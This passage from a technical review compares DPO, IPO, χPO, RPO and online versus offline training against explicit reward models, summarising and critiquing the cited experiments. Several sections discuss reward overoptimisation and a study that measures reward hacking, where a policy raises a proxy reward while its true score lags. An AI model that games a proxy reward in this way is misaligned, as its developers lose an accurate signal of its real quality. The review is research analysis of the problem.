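Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. The four preferred answers expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on reworded answers such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

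The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original sentences perfectly, on old prompts and new ones. The explicit models also ranked every reworded pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, because they almost always scored the sentence that expressed disagreement higher. Other learning rates and values of β gave the same pattern.

An accuracy near zero is more consistent with the argument about competing words than with random guessing, which should give about 50%. But the test had only two reworded sentences of each kind, and a model that misranks one combination will misrank it for every prompt. The 2% figure shows that a complete reversal can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary data.

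### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

Others had suggested a different reason for the gap, which is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, while a DPO policy seems to have to learn both skills, because raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop a related idea to explain why policies trained with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning tend to do better. They argue that a simple reward model is easier to learn from preference data than a complicated policy, and that fitting the reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

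Razin and colleagues show that the argument does not explain ranking accuracy. A very unlikely answer can become much more likely and still be very unlikely. The policy can give every correct answer a reward at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and δ is five times β. The factor is then e⁵, or about 148, so the trained policy may rank every pair of correct and incorrect answers perfectly yet write a correct answer only about once in seven million attempts.

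The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Solutions are easy to verify but believed to be hard to find. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred answer listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that did not. The team trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 more.

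The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Yet the DPO-trained models produced no correct cycles when asked to write one for each network, with one attempt per prompt, even for the training networks.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a model must be able to generate the responses its implicit reward scores. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about the quality of the policies that training produces. Razin and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain differences between policies.

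They also tested two other possible causes with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first is that an implicit reward draws on hidden representations throughout the answer, while an explicit one normally uses only the last. Averaging the explicit model's representations over the whole answer left the pattern unchanged. The second is that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Removing that term did not change the pattern either.

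### Paraphrases, translations, maths and code

For a more realistic comparison, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and separately on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the UltraFeedback test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The maths and code tests came from RewardMATH and from RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

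| Tested on | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
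| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward models did better on all four versions of the chat data. The implicit rewards were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench maths and 8 points more accurate on code, and the two types tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit rewards were 14 points more accurate on code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones when the wording changes within a familiar subject, and as well or better when the subject changes.

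Accuracy on RewardBench's maths problems depended heavily on the training data. Explicit reward models trained on general chat were close to guessing, while those trained on maths were almost perfect. Implicit rewards scored 73.7% when trained on general chat but only 51.5% when trained on other maths problems. Their 97.2% accuracy on RewardMATH must therefore have come largely from something specific to how its answers are written. This is the clearest sign in realistic data that an implicit reward can follow surface cues.

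The paraphrase results support the token-cue explanation less than they first appear to. Explicit and implicit reward models lost about the same from rewording, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and the explicit models lost more from translation. The explicit models were already ahead on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues reply that new answers to similar prompts are themselves a change of wording, since they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That is reasonable, but the token-cue explanation then rests more on the theory and the controlled tests than on any extra loss from paraphrasing.

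The claim about new subjects also needs care. When trained on RewardMATH and tested on chat, both kinds of model scored below 50%, so "as well" there means that both failed. The implicit reward did succeed on RewardBench maths after training on chat, and on code after training on either chat or maths. Razin and colleagues do not explain these successes and leave the question to future work.

### How the two papers fit together

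The token-cue explanation accounts well for Lin and colleagues' test with new answers to old prompts, where the wording changed but the subject didn't. It could also explain why their models trained on Chatbot Arena showed almost no gap on Nectar, if the answers in the two chat datasets are worded alike. It fits less easily with the move from Reddit posts to news, where the subject changed and the explicit model still did better. But the task stayed the same and the wording of the summaries changed along with the subject, so this test can't separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

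The papers disagree about accuracy on the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found the implicit and explicit rewards equally accurate on average, with the explicit model at most about 3.5 points ahead on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on the same dataset. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs. With so few pairs, much of the wording in the test answers will be new, and a reward that depends on wording should lose the most accuracy. Neither paper varied the number of pairs, so this explanation is a guess.

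They also disagree about maths and code. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B models on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of maths and code problems:

| Trained on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |

With UltraFeedback, the explicit model led by 11 points, whereas Razin and colleagues' explicit models trailed on both maths and code after training on the same dataset. The implicit rewards scored broadly alike in the two papers. Most of the difference comes from the explicit models, since Razin and colleagues' were close to chance on maths after training on 2,000 pairs. An explicit model has to learn its output weights from scratch, so it may need more data before it is useful on a new subject. If so, the implicit reward's advantage on maths could shrink or disappear with a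 dataset of ordinary size. This may not always happen, because the implicit reward led by almost 12 points in the Chatbot Arena row, where the dataset has about 22,000 pairs by Lin and colleagues' count. That dataset is smaller than UltraFeedback, but it also differs in many other ways.

Comparisons of published models do not establish whether the implicit reward transfers better, because the models' training data differ. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark paper that evaluated more than 80 models, reports that DPO models generalise poorly to popular preference test sets and vary more in performance. On a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4%, while an explicit Skywork reward model of the same size averaged 70.0%. Skywork's developers built their model specifically to judge answers and trained it on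 different data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the form of the reward.

One comparison with matched data favours DPO. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested Tulu models based on a 13-billion-parameter reference policy. For each of four training datasets, it compared an explicit reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO model. Its test pairs cover chat, safety, maths and code, and many contrast a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error.

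| Trained on | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scored higher on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, which is about as large as the average gap that Lin and colleagues found in the other direction. It lost its advantage when the testers left out the reference policy's probabilities, so using a DPO model as a judge also requires the model it started from. Two of the four subjects in *RM-Bench* are maths and code, where Razin and colleagues would expect the implicit reward to stay accurate. But the benchmark also presents every answer in three styles, from a brief summary to a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, which should be difficult for a reward that depends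 on wording. The published comparison gives only overall averages, so it is unclear where the implicit reward gained its lead.

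## DPO, IPO and SLiC pushed further from the starting model

Ranking accuracy measures how well a DPO policy judges answers, but developers mostly use the policy to write them. In their 2024 paper on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy's answers got worse as training moved it further from the reference policy. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in much the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with explicit reward models.

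### Quality rises and then falls

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries. They then trained each model with each of the three losses at seven values of β, making one pass over about 92,000 pairs of summaries. At four points during each run and at its end, the policy summarised 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset, and the order of the two was random.

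A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, for all three losses. Most runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of the data. After that the win rate dropped while the KL divergence kept growing, so these runs produced better summaries after roughly 23,000 pairs than after all 92,000.

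With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so a small difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the same shape recurs across losses and model sizes. A smaller check with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and HH-RLHF showed the same trend for DPO and SLiC. GPT-4 was again the judge, and the experiment included no model above 7 billion parameters.

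At the same β, the smallest model drifted further from the reference than the larger models, scored lower, and began to decline almost immediately. Scores declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and IPO usually ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits Azar and colleagues' reason for designing IPO, whose loss rises again once the gap between two answers passes its target.

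Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also described these curves when the win rate replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't favour one formula.

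### Length and ranking accuracy

DPO policies tend to write longer answers as training goes on, which could explain the fall in win rate. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length in the loss. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

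Answer length explained far more of the variation in the implicit reward for the smallest model than for the other two. It also explained more for policies that had stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, learns the simplest features in the data first.

The implicit reward's ranking accuracy poorly predicted summary quality. The two had little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they had a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both ranked and wrote better, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative. A developer who watches only ranking accuracy and loss can therefore miss the point at which the policy starts to get worse. Finding that point requires judging answers sampled from the policy.

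### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes rarer

As Azar and colleagues' three-answer example showed, losses like IPO's and DPO's leave the combined probability of the two recorded answers free. The loss can therefore fall while both become rarer. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3, the rejected answer 0.3, and all the answers that nobody compared 0.4. Here are two policies that training could produce:

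| | Preferred | Rejected | Unrecorded | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

For policy A, the implicit reward is ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10 for the preferred answer and ln(0.01/0.30) = −3.40 for the rejected one. The gap is 2.30, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²·³⁰), or about 0.10. Policy B has the same gap and therefore the same loss, even though the preferred answer is twice as likely under B as under the starting model and only a third as likely under A.

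Whether A is a bad policy depends on how good the unrecorded answers are, which the preference data doesn't measure. If the preferred answer is worth 1, the rejected one 0 and the unrecorded ones −1 on average, the reference policy scores −0.10, A scores −0.79 and B scores 0.26. If the unrecorded answers are instead worth 2 on average, A is the best of the three.

Rafailov and colleagues generalise the argument by writing each comparison as a row of numbers, with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 for every other possible answer. There are far more possible answers than rows, so the log-probabilities can change in many ways that leave every comparison, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Their proof that infinitely many of the best-fitting policies favour answers missing from the data needs one more condition, which conflicting labels can satisfy. If A is labelled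 better than B in one comparison and worse in another, the loss is lowest whenever the two are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or almost zero.

The loss permits policy A but does not require it. If a model had a separate adjustable score for every answer, training would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. The preferred answer's probability would have risen from 0.30 to 0.66 by the time it was ten times as likely as the rejected one. A neural network, however, uses the same weights for all its answers, so lowering the probability of a rejected answer can also lower that of a similar preferred answer.

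To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network that makes three choices in a row, each among three options. The network first learned to imitate three sequences, then learned from a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs spread it differently, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where it goes. Because a single comparison is extremely little data, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

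A fall in the probability of preferred answers doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting worse. The reference policy has usually learned to imitate those answers, so they are roughly samples of its own output. Any other policy gives such samples a lower log-probability on average, because the average drop equals the KL divergence of the reference policy from the new one, which is positive whenever the two differ. In the TL;DR runs, the win rate at first rose as held-out preferred answers became less likely, and fell only after they had become much less likely.

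### Whether this counts as overoptimisation

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the term "reward overoptimisation" to cases where a policy explores new answers and a reward model overrates them. DPO never uses a reward model to score new answers, so the problem does not arise under this definition. The paper describes DPO's failures as overfitting to the training data.

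The experiments used a synthetic gold model built on Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter policy called Alpaca. The DPO policy beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons and the PPO policy in 62%. But the standard PPO baseline had no KL penalty, and the paper attributes its poor performance to severe overoptimisation. The result shows that DPO can beat an overoptimised PPO run, but doesn't establish how it compares with a well-tuned one.

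The same paper offers evidence that reinforcement learning can work well. Its method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), keeps the reward model but also learns which next tokens are plausible given the reward model's training data. When the policy picks a token that is very unlikely in that data, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. In three PPO runs, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs with only plausible tokens, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs with implausible ones. BSPO avoids most implausible tokens, and DPO won only 26% of comparisons against it.

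Dai and colleagues disagree with Rafailov and colleagues mostly about the definition of reward hacking. Both groups say the term is not well defined for methods without a separate reward model. The narrow definition exempts DPO, but the broader one also covers cases where a model fits the preference data better while its answers get worse, and the TL;DR win rates show DPO overoptimising in this sense. Dai and colleagues do not dispute such results, and they cite earlier work in which DPO favoured answers unlike those in its data.

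Ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does worse on new ones, also doesn't fully explain the decline. In the TL;DR runs, the decline began within the first pass through the data, when every comparison was still new to the policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the trouble comes from alternatives missing from the dataset, whose effects the policy cannot check. This explanation applies to both PPO and DPO.

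### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and propose a small change to DPO called χPO. Write ρ for the ratio π/π_ref, the number of times likelier an answer has become. DPO's loss uses β log ρ as the implicit reward of each answer. The new loss uses β(ρ + log ρ) and caps the gap between the two answers:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi(\rho_w) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\right), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log \rho$$

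The formula comes from repeating DPO's derivation with a second penalty next to the KL divergence. This is the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\rho - 1)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\rho] - 1\right)$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so the two differ greatly for rare answers. In the one-in-a-trillion example based on Kwa and colleagues' analysis, the policy's KL divergence is 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 500,000.

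The average ratio also limits how far a learned reward can mislead the policy. Let e be the error in the learned reward for an answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\rho\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\rho^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

The average error on the new policy's answers is at most √(1 + 2D) times the root mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, where D is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. If the preference pairs came from the reference policy, more data makes the root mean squared error smaller. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and a divergence of 1.5, the average error is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

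If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, DPO's ideal policy can make an answer up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as it was under the starting model. For χPO, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a dataset that happens to miss two rare answers, one good and one bad. The data can't show which is which, so the learner may mistake the bad answer for the good one. The next table shows their example worked out for ten comparisons and β = 0.1. The chance that ten comparisons contain neither rare answer is about 12%.

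| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

DPO and χPO learned the same wrong reward. DPO shifted almost all its probability to the answers that reward favored and performed far worse than the reference policy, while χPO still improved on the reference. DPO also made every answer in the dataset less likely, including the common, decent one. Researchers see the same fall in likelihood in real training.

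With a more cautious β of 0.5, DPO's average true reward in this small case would be 0.33, close to χPO's. But χPO's advantage grows with the amount of data. In the example, the two rare answers become rarer as the dataset grows, so a policy's average true reward should come close to the common answer's reward of 0.5. Even with the best β for each method, χPO approaches this reward exponentially faster than DPO.

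Under the general theorem, χPO needs enough data to cover the policy it has to match, while DPO may need data that covers every policy it could have chosen. The proof assumes that the comparisons are between answers from the reference policy, so the guarantee does not apply to the many developers who train on a public dataset of other models' answers.

### An added supervised loss

A second remedy keeps DPO's loss and adds the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer:

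$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

This distinguishes the two policies in the earlier example. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.33 for policy A, which made the preferred answer rarer, and 0.15 for policy B.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a deeper reason for the extra term. Many reward functions fit a limited dataset almost equally well, so the paper's objective scores each policy with one that fits the data reasonably well while making the policy look as poor as possible next to a baseline policy. Under this objective, a policy gains little from answers that only some of the plausible reward functions rate highly. For a policy trained directly on preferences, the objective becomes DPO's loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's answers, which is the formula above when the preferred answers serve as the baseline.

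Dai and colleagues tested this method, under the name RPO, next to plain DPO. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Against the starting model | Against PPO without a KL penalty | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9 | 62.3 | 26.3 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 70.6 | 66.6 | 29.7 |

The supervised loss added a modest three to five points in every comparison. These results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether the added loss prevents a decline as the policy moves further from the reference model.

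According to Huang and colleagues, the known guarantees for DPO with a supervised loss need a convexity condition that language models do not meet. They prove that without this condition the method can fail on a problem much like the one with two rare answers.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, found that both remedies can fail when labels are wrong by chance. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad answer 0. Under Bradley-Terry, a labeller picks the bad one 27% of the time. If the bad answer appears in hundreds of comparisons, these mistakes average out. If it appears only once, its only label may be wrong.

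They construct problems with three possible answers in which a rare, bad answer wins its only comparison. For a dataset of any size, in one such problem DPO and IPO have at least roughly a one in ten chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever their settings. The same holds for χPO when β is at most 1/3. This result does not contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, because the comparisons here do not come from the reference policy.

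Conversely, training can suppress a good answer that the reference policy already used often, if that answer is rare in the preference data and loses its only comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can make a policy that was initially the best available lose more than 0.1, again at least about one time in ten. DPO, DPO with a supervised loss, and IPO and χPO at small settings all have this weakness. The supervised loss can't help when the good answer is labelled "rejected", since it only raises the probability of answers labelled "preferred".

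Their own method, POWER-DL, gives less influence to poorly covered answers and gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs until those pairs stop affecting training. They report scores up to 13.0 points above DPO's on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points above on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat answers. Like the win rates for RPO, these scores are for finished models, so they do not show how quality changes with distance from the reference policy.

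### Conservative training followed by reinforcement learning

All these remedies keep the policy closer to answers that the data supports. Developers often follow DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage makes the second stage less safe, contrary to what one would expect.

One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. It then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward. The true score was the share of problems with the correct final answer. To measure reward hacking, the study divided both scores by their starting values, then added up the gap between them over the steps where the proxy was higher. The totals were 31 for β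 = 0.31, 43 for β = 1.00 and 146 for β = 2.38, so the most conservative policy showed the most reward hacking.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from three values of β, with no error bars, and three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measured difference was negative for most of training, meaning the proxy reward had risen less than the true score relative to where each began. In the run with the smallest β it reached about minus three million, which suggests the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The totals count only the positive values. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than how conservative the first stage was.

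Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, leaving less room for real improvement in the second stage. But their measure of variety was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should increase with β. The idea that a high β in the first stage can make later results worse is still worth testing, with more values of β, repeated runs and the same penalty in the second stage.

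## Whether the weakness lies in skipping the reward model or in using old data

Standard DPO drops both the separate reward model and the fresh answers that PPO uses, so either difference could explain why one produces a better policy than the other. Separating them requires methods that change only one of the two:

| | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, judged by the policy's own implicit reward |
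| Separate reward model | Preference distillation | PPO; online or iterative DPO, judged by a reward model |

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss, but at every training step the current policy generates new pairs of answers and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. Iterative DPO, which Lin and colleagues used, does the same in larger rounds, so the policy trains on a whole batch of labelled answers before generating the next. Preference distillation keeps the original pairs but uses a reward model to estimate how strongly people would prefer one answer to the other.

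The judge is usually a reward model trained on the original preference dataset. If it is a person or another language model instead, the policy is trained with information that offline DPO didn't have, so the comparison is unfair.

### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Their four tasks were TL;DR, Chatbot Arena, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Following Gao and colleagues, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model as the gold judge and used it to relabel every pair.

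The researchers trained the 770-million-parameter offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs. A preference model is a kind of reward model that takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that one is better. This model then labelled the answers that the policy wrote during training. The researchers used the gold model to measure how often each policy beat a strong fixed policy.

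Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Lack of tuning for the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference, because the offline results pool several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting based partly on earlier tuning for summaries. However, all the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment does not show how either method performs on new prompts.

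Only the online runs used a preference model, so this comparison still changes both factors. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

### Coverage and quality of the data

Online training might work better than offline training because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label. Training on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, so the policy saw the same answers and labels, but no longer at the point in training when it was likely to write those answers.

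Shuffling removed most of the advantage of online data. The shuffled data was little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. This is the paper's best evidence that freshness itself matters, because the preference model labelled both the shuffled and the online data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

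Another possibility was that the original answers were too poor. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both answers in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these much better answers barely improved on the starting policy. In theory, offline IPO should produce a policy better than the one that wrote the data, but here it produced a far worse one. They suggest the theory fails because it assumes every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data.

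They also varied where the two answers in each pair came from. Pairing an answer from the starting policy with one from an early stage of online training worked better than pairing answers from an early and a late stage. Both kinds of pair contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one, so the contrast alone was not enough. The more useful pairs also included answers the policy was already likely to give. Even these pairs did not consistently beat the original dataset, whose answers the starting policy had already learned to imitate.

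### Better classifiers that write worse answers

The preference models picked the better answer more often than policies of the same size, but the results did not suggest that an offline policy would write better answers if it ranked them more accurately. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the preference dataset correctly, while online policies ranked slightly below 50% correctly and still wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to win rate, much as Rafailov and colleagues found on TL;DR.

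A policy can write well and still rank the dataset's pairs badly, because the dataset may contain few of the answers the policy now gives. Suppose the dataset prefers answer A to answer B, but the policy has learned to give a better answer, C, 98% of the time. If the policy makes B slightly more likely relative to A than the reference policy did, it ranks the pair wrongly. This has almost no effect on what users see. Offline training adjusts the ratio between A and B and affects C only indirectly, while online training soon compares C with its close alternatives.

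In these experiments, every method made the dataset's preferred answers less likely, and offline training did so the most. No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own answers significantly better than chance. If the gold preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would rank every pair correctly, so all of these policies were far from optimal.

### Other losses and larger models

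IPO, like DPO, learns from the contrast between two answers. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better answer in each pair and ignore the other. With this loss, online training still beat offline training on two of the three tasks they report, but the two did about equally well on Chatbot Arena. Training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains much more of the gap when the policy only imitates the better answers, and the importance of timing seems to depend partly on the loss.

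Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, reached higher win rates at roughly the same KL divergence. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset narrowed only slowly as policies grew. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster. The largest policy is small by current standards, and the results do not show whether the gap eventually closes.

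### Why a detour through a reward model can help

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues question how it could be. The labels on fresh answers come from a reward model trained on the original preferences, so those labels can't contain new information about what people want.

They prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. In the simplest version, β is 1 and a bonus for varied answers replaces the KL penalty. Every policy π defines a reward, log π(y|x). Suppose direct training on the preference pairs finds the policy π̂. If reward models can express exactly the same rewards as policies, the best-fitting reward is r̂ = log π̂. The best policy for that reward is then

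$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

The second stage produces the same policy as direct training. When a reference policy is included, this result is the equivalence between RLHF and DPO that Azar and colleagues also proved.

Real training did not behave this way. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with offline DPO and what they call online DPO, using the same starting checkpoint, data and DPO settings for both. In online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, an explicit reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. Because the policy wrote all the summaries before training began, this is closer to one round of iterative DPO. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the online DPO policy to those from the offline DPO policy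 after the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Several explanations did not fit the results:

- More training data did not account for the gain. Adding prompts nearly tripled the number of machine-labelled pairs but barely changed the win rate.
- The reward model did not need varied data. When all the original pairs came from the starting policy, with GPT-4o's labels, a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. Starting from the original policy, however, online DPO only matched offline DPO.
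- Both methods had the same penalty for leaving the reference policy, so a difference in the form of the penalty could not explain the gap.

Their own explanation has two premises. The first is that good answers are easier to recognise than to produce, so the reward is a simpler function than the best policy. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. The second premise is that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they have the capacity for complicated ones.

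If both hold, fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but are not best for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, direct training would find the same policy as the two-stage method if it searched only the smaller set. They know of no convenient way to restrict the search this way without fitting the reward model first.

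Two results support this account. Explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than rewards built from a policy's probabilities, and chose better summaries in best-of-n. Reward models much smaller than the policy also chose summaries about as well as ones the policy's size, which suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one. But the number of human labels may have limited the larger reward models. Explicit rewards would also have an advantage if Razin and colleagues' argument about wording is right. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

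Their argument about information is compatible with the shuffling experiment. Fresh answers, meaning those the current policy gives, add nothing that a perfect optimiser could not work out from the reward model. But ordinary training takes a limited number of imperfect steps, and Tang and colleagues' policies ended up far from the optimum. Fresh answers may make those steps more useful.

### All four combinations in one experiment

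Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, report results for all four cells of the table. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the gold reward. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new answers per prompt.

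Their distillation method, DP3O, first fits an explicit reward model to the original pairs. DPO treats the recorded choice as certain. DP3O instead gives it the probability

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

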